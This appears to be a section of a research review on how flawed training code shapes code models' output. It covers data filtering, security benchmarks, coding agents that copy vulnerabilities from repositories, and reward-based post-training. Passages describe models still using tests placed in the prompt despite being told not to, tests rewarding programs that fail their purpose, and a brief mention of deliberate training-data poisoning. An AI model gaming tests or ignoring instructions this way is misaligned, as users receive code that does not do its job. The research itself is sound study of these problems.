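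Searching for fixes misses flaws that nobody has fixed, so a file without a recorded fix isn't necessarily sound. About 53% of the files in the smaller set were first versions that no later commit had changed. Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect that people rarely use such code, since the first version of a frequently used program is seldom free of errors. They didn't test this, and a small, finished function may need no changes.

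The audit also doesn't show that these flaws affect models. Jahanshahi and Mockus assume that flawed training data can lead to flawed output but acknowledge that direct evidence for this was lacking.

### Fine-tuning on cleaned code

Improta and colleagues tested the link by fine-tuning the same model on two versions of a dataset. They started with the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder, which had already completed its pretraining and learned to follow instructions. One copy was trained on all 4.4 million functions, each paired with a description. The other was trained on the 4.16 million that remained after the team deleted every function with a Semgrep warning or a syntax error. Each model then wrote the same 551,641 functions:

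| Measure | Before fine-tuning | All functions | Cleaned functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with a Semgrep warning | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Output with a syntax error | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| HumanEval pass@1 | 39% | 51% | 50% |

The model trained on all the data produced flagged code at close to the rate in its training data, as expected of a model trained to imitate that data. Deleting about 6% of the data cut the rate of flagged code in the model's output by almost two-thirds. HumanEval scores differed by one point, which was not statistically significant.

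The improvement was smaller for the more serious flaws. The paper gives the total number of warnings and the share in each category, which together imply these approximate counts:

| Type of warning | All functions | Cleaned functions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | 18,400 | 4,600 | −75% |
| Maintainability | 47,900 | 13,800 | −71% |
| Security | 5,000 | 2,800 | −45% |
| Correctness | 1,900 | 1,300 | −32% |
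| All warnings | 73,300 | 22,500 | −69% |

Best-practice warnings cover habits such as opening a file without specifying its text encoding. The overall drop of nearly two-thirds in flagged functions therefore overstates the effect on security and correctness, though the 45% drop in security warnings is substantial.

The experiment also used the same tool, Semgrep, to select the training data and check the model's output, so it mainly shows that removing a recognisable pattern makes a model write it less often. It can't show whether flaws that Semgrep misses became less common too. The nearly unchanged HumanEval score suggests that logic errors did not become less common.

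One of the paper's examples illustrates the difference between a warning and a real flaw. Both models were asked to create a hashed column from a vehicle's listing number. The first used MD5, an old hash function that is unsafe for digital signatures, and the second used the stronger SHA-256. Semgrep counts the switch to SHA-256 as a security improvement, but MD5 would probably do no harm if the column only labels rows.

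Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clean Code, Better Models*, repaired their training data rather than deleting parts of it. They worked on code smells, which are signs of poor design such as unclear names, deeply nested conditions or too many parameters. Such code may work but be hard to maintain. The analyser SonarQube found about 203,000 smells in the Python part of CodeSearchNet, a collection of some 450,000 functions with descriptions. Two-thirds of the smells concerned names. The team had DeepSeek-Coder-V2 rewrite the affected code, which removed 91.6% of the smells.

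They then fine-tuned three models on the original and the cleaned functions. Each model wrote 1,000 functions from descriptions and, in a separate test, filled in missing lines that had to pass the project's own tests:

| Model | Training data | Smells in 1,000 functions | Completion pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | None added | 152 | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Original | 159 | 73.1% |
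| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Cleaned | 62 | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | None added | 137 | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | Original | 167 | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | Cleaned | 34 | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | None added | 126 | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Original | 154 | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Cleaned | 26 | 88.3% |

Cleaning reduced the smells by 61% to 83% compared with training on the original functions. Better names account for much of this reduction, but smells unrelated to naming also fell by more than half in all three models.

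Models fine-tuned on the replacement code scored 6 to 10 points higher on completion than models fine-tuned on the original functions. Fine-tuning on the original functions had made every model worse, so the gain over the models before fine-tuning was smaller, at 1 to 7 points. Some of that gain may come from distillation, as with SwallowCode, because DeepSeek-Coder-V2 wrote the replacement code.

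The repairs also introduced errors. In 50 projects with working tests, 8.7% of repairs made tests fail, as did 27.6% of repairs to long parameter lists. These errors evidently didn't outweigh the benefits in this experiment. But neither code smells nor completion scores measure security, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about vulnerabilities.

A third experiment tested only security and was too small to settle much. Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, started with 113,811 CodeSearchNet functions and removed the 6% flagged by Bandit, a security analyser for Python. They fine-tuned one copy of CodeT5, an older code model, on all the functions and another on the filtered set, then tested both on five prompts. Most of the output was too broken to judge. Only one prompt separated the models. The model trained on all the functions inserted a username directly into a database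 query, which lets an attacker change the query, while the model trained on the filtered set used safe placeholders. Both answers needed repairs before they would run, and Xia and Alalfi call the evidence weak.

Other researchers have deliberately inserted vulnerable code into training data. This poisoning is a different threat from the accidental flaws in public repositories.

### Evidence from pretraining

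All three experiments changed only the fine-tuning data. The models had already seen flawed code in pretraining, and cleaning the data for a short final stage of training on one kind of task may affect their output more than the same cleaning would in pretraining. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, recommends removing known vulnerable code before pretraining. Testing this directly would require pretraining two otherwise identical models, one with the vulnerable files and one without.

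Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, come closest to this by studying models whose pretraining data is largely public. They took 16,899 Java bugs that programmers had fixed by changing a single statement, and checked whether the buggy and fixed versions appeared in The Stack v2. Neither version appeared for 67% of the pairs, only the fixed version for 14%, only the buggy version for 7%, and both for 13%.

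The team tested models from the StarCoder2 family and two others trained partly on The Stack v2. They gave each model the code before the statement and sampled five continuations. In every group, including pairs the models had probably never seen, the models wrote the buggy statement far more often than the fixed one. They wrote the bug most often when only the bug was in the training data. When only the fix was in the training data, some models wrote it slightly more often and others did not.

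The team also measured which version each model found easier to predict, using perplexity. The table shows the share of pairs in which it was the fix:

| In The Stack v2 | StarCoder2 7B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fix | 62% | 54% |
| Neither version | 57% | 56% |
| Both versions | 51% | 49% |
| Only the bug | 44% | 44% |

Having only the bug in the data lowered the figure by 12 or 13 points compared with pairs the models hadn't seen. Having only the fix raised it by 5 points for StarCoder2 and lowered it by 2 for SmolLM3. But by another measure, which uses the least likely token in each statement, the models favoured the fix in at least 68% of pairs in every group.

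These comparisons are observational, so something other than the training data may explain them. Bugs that appeared only in their buggy form had lasted an average of 14,152 commits before anyone fixed them, more than twice the average for all pairs. These mistakes may look especially natural to both programmers and models. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of research on data and code quality, also points out that a model's architecture, prompt and sampling method influence the flaws in its output.

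The high rate of bugs in unseen pairs suggests that models learn common kinds of mistake as well as particular buggy lines. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) reports a milder version of this problem, in which models were about as likely to write the buggy version as the correct one on code where programmers had made mistakes. If models do learn common kinds of mistake, removing known bugs from a corpus will only partly help, because the same kinds of mistake appear in files that nobody has flagged.

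### Deleting a flawed file or replacing it

When a developer finds a flawed file, the simplest response is to delete it. Jahanshahi and Mockus instead propose replacing it with the fixed version from the project's history.

Replacing insecure files with safe versions reduces their share of the corpus more than deleting them does, because each replacement also adds a safe example. In the encryption example, deleting half of the insecure files lowered ECB's share from 60% to 43%, whereas replacing them would lower it to 30%. If nine in ten of the insecure files were removed, ECB's share would fall to 13% with deletion and 6% with replacement.

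Replacement also keeps the rest of the file. A vulnerability may occupy two lines of a thousand-line library, and deletion removes the other 998 as well. This loss matters most for code that handles passwords, databases or network connections, which requires care and tends to contain security flaws. Deleting every suspicious file could leave a model with too few examples of such code. The stable HumanEval score in Improta and colleagues' experiment doesn't rule this out, because HumanEval doesn't test the ability to write it.

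Replacing a file also does less harm than deleting it when a commit message wrongly suggests that the file had a bug. Deletion loses a good file, while replacement usually swaps it for a slightly newer version. Jahanshahi and Mockus therefore suggest applying all available updates, whether or not the commit message mentions a fix.

The main limitation is that a fixed version has to exist, which by the audit's estimate is true of about 1.5% of the smaller set. The newer version may contain new bugs or need a later fix itself, so a developer would have to repeat the process. It may also already be in the dataset, which would require another round of deduplication, and it may contain the solution to a benchmark problem, such as one in SWE-bench.

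A model can write a replacement where no human fix exists, but the replacement may not work correctly, as the failed tests in Xue and colleagues' experiment show. Human fixes also vary in quality, but they have at least been used and reviewed within the project.

It isn't clear how much a model learns from the fix itself. Al-Kaswan and colleagues' results suggest that including the bug does more harm than including the fix does good. If so, deletion would achieve most of the benefit. Improta's team only deleted functions and Xue's team only rewrote them, so we can't compare the two methods from their results. A comparison would require three versions of the same corpus, with the flawed files kept, deleted or replaced.

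The fixes could also be useful after pretraining. *DeepGuard* (2026) describes a method that uses just 803 pairs of vulnerable and secure programs to teach models to write secure code. The audit's 19,944 files and their later versions could provide about 25 times as many pairs, though someone would first have to remove those in which the commit fixed a different file.

### Security flaws in the code of current models

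Veracode, which sells security scanning for software, has tested new models several times since July 2025. In each of its 80 tasks, a model completes code that it could write securely or insecurely. The tasks cover four programming languages and four kinds of weakness, and the prompts don't mention security.

In the first round of testing, models wrote vulnerable code in 45% of cases, a pass rate of 55%, according to Help Net Security's *AI can write your code* (2025). Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) still put the average pass rate at about 55%, and its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reported 56% in July. In October 2026, Veracode (2026) reported the first clear improvement, to 62%, so the latest measured rate of vulnerable output is 38%.

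Over the same period, nearly all of the generated code had valid syntax, and scores on HumanEval and MBPP approached their maximum. Security did not improve nearly as fast. Even the recent rise in security scores partly reflects which models Veracode included, since it ranked 11 models in July and 18 in October. The test probably didn't become easier, because Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Max scored 50% both times.

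The best models have hardly improved in a year. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol led the October 2026 ranking with 73%. Veracode gives the previous record as 68%, but Veracode (2025) reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini in autumn 2025.

The pass rates differ enormously between weaknesses:

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Pass rate, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure cryptography | The program uses a broken or risky algorithm | 87% |
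| SQL injection | User input can change a database query | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting | User input can run as code in someone else's browser | 18% |
| Log injection | User input can create false entries in a log | 13% |

These four figures average about 51%, so they probably include older models as well as the 18 in the ranking. Veracode attributes most of the recent gain to models avoiding cross-site scripting more often. It argues that they can learn to do this by recognising patterns, whereas preventing log injection requires following data through several functions.

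Another possible explanation is that models imitate common practice. Tutorials and libraries have promoted safe database queries for many years, but programmers often write user input to a log without cleaning it. If the insecure version is typical, a model that predicts public code well will tend to write it. Veracode did not examine training data, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

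More specialised training on code doesn't seem to help by itself. In the July 2026 results, coding models averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%. Models that reason before answering did somewhat better, at 56% compared with 51% for those that don't.

Veracode chose tasks that invite these mistakes and tested models without the scanners and reviewers a company might use, so 38% is not the share of all AI-written code that is vulnerable. Other benchmarks give very different rates. *SecureForge* (2026) reports that more than 13% of frontier models' output was vulnerable even when the prompt asked for secure code and included a static analyser's rules. *Broken by Default* (2026) used formal verification to find flaws, and a similar request lowered the average rate for five older models from 64.8% to 60.8%. The request helped a little with authentication and cryptography, but memory allocation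 mistakes were about as common as before.

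## What better training data does not change

Curating the training data changes how likely a code model is to write each continuation, but the model still continues the code it is given. That code comes from the user's project, which often already contains bugs, outdated practices and half-finished work.

### Why filtering leaves a gap between contexts

Suppose that in some corpus, the next function has a bug 10% of the time after clean code and 60% of the time after buggy code. A filter removes half of the buggy continuations and none of the good ones. Of every 100 continuations after clean code, 5 buggy and 90 good ones remain, so the bug rate falls to 5.3%. After buggy code, 30 buggy and 40 good ones remain, and the rate is still 42.9%. Stricter filters give these rates:

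| Buggy continuations removed | Bug rate after clean code | Bug rate after buggy code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 42.9% |
| 80% | 2.2% | 23.1% |
| 93% | 0.8% | about 10% |

In the reweighting formula, such a filter multiplies the odds of a bug by the same factor in every context. The odds start at 1 to 9 after clean code and 3 to 2 after buggy code, and halving them gives 1 to 18 and 3 to 4. Both before and after filtering, the odds are 13.5 times as high after buggy code as after clean code.

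Existing tools can remove far fewer than 93% of flaws. The detector in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* catches 63%. If a filter matched that rate and never removed a good continuation, 36% of the continuations of buggy code would still contain bugs.

Real filters usually remove whole files, which makes buggy beginnings rarer in the training data but not in users' projects. If none remained in the data, what the model writes after a buggy beginning would depend on how it generalises from clean code.

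### Completing a function that already has a bug

The Codex team put its bugs in finished examples that came before the task. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) put bugs inside the function that the model had to complete. For one dataset, they took solutions to HumanEval problems, replaced an operator with its opposite, such as + with −, and cut the solution off somewhere after the change. They kept only changes that made the full solution fail its tests, which gave 1,896 unfinished functions. For another dataset, they collected rejected contest programs that the same programmer had later corrected, and gave the models the first half of the rejected version.

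The table shows pass@1, in per cent, for the larger model from each of the two families in the main comparison:

| Code the model received | HumanEval, CodeGen 2B | HumanEval, InCoder 6B | Contests, CodeGen 2B | Contests, InCoder 6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct beginning | 54.9 | 50.6 | 37.8 | 32.3 |
| Buggy beginning | 3.1 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Buggy beginning deleted | 9.3 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 6.4 |
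| Suspicious line rewritten before completion | 24.9 | 16.4 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Whole program repaired after completion | 23.6 | 25.2 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

On the HumanEval functions, pass@1 for the four models compared fell from 41.1–54.9% when the partial code they were given was correct to 0.5–3.1% when it contained a bug. On the contest programs, it fell from 24.1–37.8% to 1.2–4.3%. The models would have done better with no partial code than with buggy code.

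These results are weaker evidence of imitation than they appear. When Dinh and colleagues inspected the failures of one CodeGen model, they found that in about 90% of cases it had written the usual ending, as if the bug weren't there. The datasets contain only beginnings for which the original ending fails, so a model that writes the usual ending is almost certain to fail. The experiment therefore shows that the models didn't adjust for existing bugs, but it doesn't show that those bugs led them to write more.

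A model trained to predict typical code can still be expected to overlook a bug in the code it is completing. If the beginning of a program matches a standard solution except for one operator, the rest most probably matches the standard solution too. Cleaner training data would contain even fewer of these buggy beginnings, so it is unlikely to teach a model to handle them.

Repair tools helped more with the artificial bugs than with real ones, and they sometimes damaged correct code. When the beginning of the program was correct, running a repair tool on the finished program lowered CodeGen 2B's score on the HumanEval functions from 54.9% to 27.7%.

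Models also struggle when the visible code is correct but the next line is one a programmer once got wrong. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* describes a test on 546 real Java bugs, in which models saw only the code before the faulty line. GPT-4 reproduced the corrected line exactly in 12.27% of cases, compared with 29.85% for similar lines that had never been faulty. Exact matching counts a correct line as a failure if it is worded differently, so the true success rates are probably higher. Generating several answers and choosing the one most like the others did little to reduce the errors. That method favours the most typical answer, even when it is wrong.

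### Coding agents in insecure repositories

A modern coding agent searches a repository, reads the files it considers relevant and runs the code it writes, so it has many chances to notice a flaw. It also reads far more existing code than older models did. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vulnerabilities spread from that code to new code.

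One test used 20 tasks from five widely used C and C++ projects. In each task, the researchers deleted a piece of code that had once contained a memory-safety vulnerability and asked an agent to rewrite it from a short description. They prepared two versions of the repository, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere included the necessary safety check. An answer passed if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the vulnerability no longer did so.

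All five agents, including the newest models in the test, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did much worse in the insecure version. The gap ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91% of runs when the similar code was secure and 42% when it was not.

The agents had to rely on the surrounding code for these tasks, so Sun and colleagues could not include a neutral version without it. The gap therefore combines the harm from insecure examples with the help from secure ones. Their other test separates these effects. Agents wrote 96 new web applications, either alone or in a project with up to five finished applications that they didn't need to consult. Insecure finished applications lowered the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with working alone, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.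 Context seems to matter much less when the agent can do the task without it.

Neighbours whose vulnerabilities could not occur in the new application had little effect, which suggests that the agents copy specific solutions to similar problems. Codex might instead have inferred from flawed code that the project's author was careless. If the agents were making that inference, any kind of vulnerability should have made their work worse.

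Many of the agents' mistakes were not due to ignorance. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, they identified the vulnerability 69.9% of the time. When asked to explain the code, they reported following code elsewhere in the repository 76.5% of the time. These after-the-fact explanations may not describe what caused the choice, but the experiment had shown independently that the repository's code affected it.

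Instructions changed the size of the effect without removing it. Telling agents to follow the project's style doubled the harm to GLM 5.3 from insecure neighbouring code, from 4.5 to 9 points, and increased the benefit of secure neighbouring code. A warning not to copy bugs brought Claude Opus 5 back to the level it reached when working alone, but made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. The warning also reduced the agents' benefit from secure code compared with the style instruction. They became more cautious about all existing code, not just the insecure parts.

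An agent's own earlier work is part of its context too. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models performed long series of simple steps, such as looking up numbers and adding them. Their past mistakes led to further mistakes, and asking them to check their work did not fully solve the problem. Keeping only the most recent steps in the context helped. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect does not depend on model size, and it disappears when the model reasons before answering.

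The coding agents also ran with reasoning switched on but still copied vulnerabilities. This may be because existing code is often the best available guide to how a new function should look, whereas an earlier error in a sum is never worth following.

### Reasons to keep flawed code

A filter that removed every flawed file would leave the model few examples of someone noticing a mistake and correcting it. Dinh and colleagues suspect that a shortage of such examples already limits models. Some of the models they tested seemed to react to a bug but could not work around it, and the researchers conjecture that workarounds are rare in high-quality code.

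Ordinary files contain few repairs because programmers overwrite their mistakes. The repairs are in the version history, where each commit links an old version to a new one. If a training document contains the flawed version followed by the corrected one, the model is trained to predict the correction from the flawed code.

In the invented example, 60 of every 100 continuations after buggy code were buggy. Adding 100 documents in which buggy code is followed by a repair would lower that rate to 30%, compared with about 43% from filtering out half of the buggy continuations. Doing both would lower it to about 18%. These figures assume that the model treats a repair in a commit like any other continuation. It might instead learn to make repairs only when the text looks like a commit, and still produce buggy continuations in ordinary files.

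Another way to keep flawed code in the training data is to label code by quality, as Korbak and colleagues tried for coding style. The labels are only as accurate as the tool that assigns them. Suppose the tool labels all good continuations as good, but also labels half of the buggy ones as good. A model that fits this data and is asked for good code will still write a bug 42.9% of the time after buggy code, the same rate as if a filter had removed the other half of the buggy continuations.

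With labels, the model still trains on code that a filter would have deleted, so it can learn what a flaw looks like. A model that has rarely seen ECB encryption might not recognise it as a problem in a user's project.

The argument for keeping flawed files in the corpus applies only when they come with a fix or an accurate label.

### Requirements that no training file contains

Even a corpus of excellent code can't show what a particular user wants. Suppose 70% of the people who ask for some function want the version easiest to read, 30% want the fastest one, and their requests don't indicate which. A model that writes the two versions in these proportions gives people what they want 58% of the time. If curation removed every fast version from the training data, the figure would rise to 70%, but the people who want the fastest version would never get it. To do better, the model has to ask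 the user or look for evidence in the project, such as a script that measures running time.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real C++ project. The task was to add a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and the others directly to the error output, `std::cerr`. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there. The project's maintainer would not have accepted this version.

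FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, maker of the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote its tasks and grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. The criteria cover whether a change is correct, follows the project's conventions, touches only the necessary code and includes useful tests. A solution that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero. Other solutions receive a weighted score, so the results are not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge (accept into the project).

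Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder edition of the benchmark, with larger changes and more requirements that the prompt doesn't state. For example, a prompt may report a bug in one part of the code when a similar part has the same bug, and a thorough agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous edition, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. Kimi K3, a model with publicly available weights, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% in November 2026.

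This gap remains even though the developers of these models curated the pretraining data and did extensive post-training. The scores don't show how much of the gap comes from unstated requirements, because the tasks are also long and technically difficult.

Accepted human code doesn't always meet the standard either. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and the audit of these solutions often revealed subtle edge cases. In one case, an agent found a security vulnerability in the merged code. A training set containing only code that maintainers had approved would therefore still have flaws.

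METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 changes written by models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Nearly all these changes had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change, and they approved only 68% of the human-written ones. After adjusting for this, METR estimates that they would have rejected about half of the model-written changes that passed the tests.

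The 68% figure shows how much the standard depends on who reviews a change and when. METR also points out that the models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise a change after review. Better prompts might have fixed many of the problems with style and conventions.

Curation can't settle which of a project's habits an agent should copy. An agent has to follow a project's conventions to write a change that its maintainers will accept, but the agents in Sun and colleagues' tests also spread vulnerabilities by copying habits. An agent should copy the way a project logs its warnings, for example, but not the way it skips a safety check. Telling the two apart requires judging what the code is for, and a filter applied before training can't do that for a project the model hasn't seen yet.

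### Changing the objective after pretraining

Post-training, which shapes how a pretrained model responds to users, can address some of these problems more directly. The simplest form trains the model on requests paired with good answers. The model still learns by imitation, with the same loss as in pretraining, but the examples are closer to how people will use it. Codex-S was trained this way, as was X-Coder in its first stage.

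Training on preferences changes the objective. People or models compare two answers to the same request, a scoring model learns to predict their choices, and further training raises the probability of answers with high scores. This can teach a model to ask questions or keep a change small, even if that behaviour is rare in public code. But a person who reads two programs without running them may prefer the tidier one and miss its bug.

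For code, developers can also run tests and reward the model when its program passes. In the invented example, pretraining favours a model that copies the corpus, writing a bug 60% of the time after buggy code, over one that writes a bug only 10% of the time. A reward of 1 for each correct program and 0 for each buggy one favours the second model instead, since its average reward is 0.9 and the first model's is 0.4.

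Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If q₀ is the original model's distribution, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best distribution is

q(y|x) = q₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Σ_y q₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

This has the same form as the reweighting formula, with exp(r/β) as the weight. With β = 0.25, a correct program counts about 55 times as much as a buggy one, and the bug rate after buggy code falls from 60% to 2.7%. A filter would have to remove 98% of the buggy continuations to match that. Tests make such strong weights possible because they check programs the model has written for a known task, whereas most files in a public corpus have no tests that will run.

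### When tests reward the wrong code

Training on a reward can improve only what the reward measures. If no test sends an oversized input to a function, the versions with and without a length check earn the same reward. They then have the same weight in the formula, so the model keeps writing them in the same proportions as before. Sun and colleagues could detect the missing checks only because they had an input that triggered each vulnerability.

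Tests can also accept a program that doesn't do its job. The maintainers in METR's study rejected some changes for poor style, and others because they failed to fix the reported bug or broke something else despite passing the tests. METR studied evaluation, not training, but a developer who used the same tests as a training reward would have rewarded those changes.

Models also make heavy use of any tests in the prompt. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui, 2025) tested five models on 148 difficult Python tasks. The models included Phi-4 and OpenCoder, whose developers had carefully curated their training data. When the prompt contained only a description of the task, the models' pass@1 scores were between 15.5% and 24.4%. When it also contained the tests, the scores rose to between 37.2% and 54.7%, including runs in which the prompt told the models not to use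 the tests.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which rewards a model for using every clue in its context. But they varied only the prompts, and all five models had also been post-trained, so the experiment can't show which stage was responsible. Part of the gain may also be legitimate in ordinary use, since tests specify details that a short description leaves out. The results do show that an instruction does little to stop a model from using helpful information in its context, much like the warnings in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

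More careful grading reduces these problems but takes more work. FrontierCode's graders run the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, and use a language model to judge style. The task authors also try to get a high score with a deliberately bad solution, so that they can close any loopholes they find. Each task takes more than 40 hours, so few developers could produce enough of them to train a model on these tasks alone.

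### How pretraining limits post-training

The formula for rewards also shows why pretraining data still matters. If the original model never writes a certain program, q₀ is zero, and no reward can raise the program's probability above zero. A program that the model writes very rarely causes a similar problem in practice. If the model tries each task eight times, with a one in ten chance of writing a correct program on each attempt, at least one attempt succeeds on 57% of tasks. If the chance is one in a thousand, that falls to 0.8%, and the model gets almost nothing to learn from.

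Codex solved far more HumanEval problems with a hundred attempts at each than with one, so it had plenty of ability that post-training could draw out. Curation can add to this ability by supplying examples of a library or technique that the model would otherwise rarely use. A filter can also reduce it by removing the only files that show how to write a device driver.

The limit isn't absolute. Practice on easy tasks can make success on harder ones more likely, and post-training can include solutions from people or stronger models, as in the X-Coder experiment.

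It is much less clear whether the gains from curation last through post-training. The SwallowCode team varied only the data for continued pretraining, and Improta and colleagues varied only the data for fine-tuning. To see how the stages interact, researchers could pretrain one model on curated code and another on uncurated code, then test both before and after identical post-training. If post-training closed most of the gap, developers could spend less on filtering and more on tests. Testing the same models in repositories with known flaws would also show whether either stage makes them less likely to copy a mistake.
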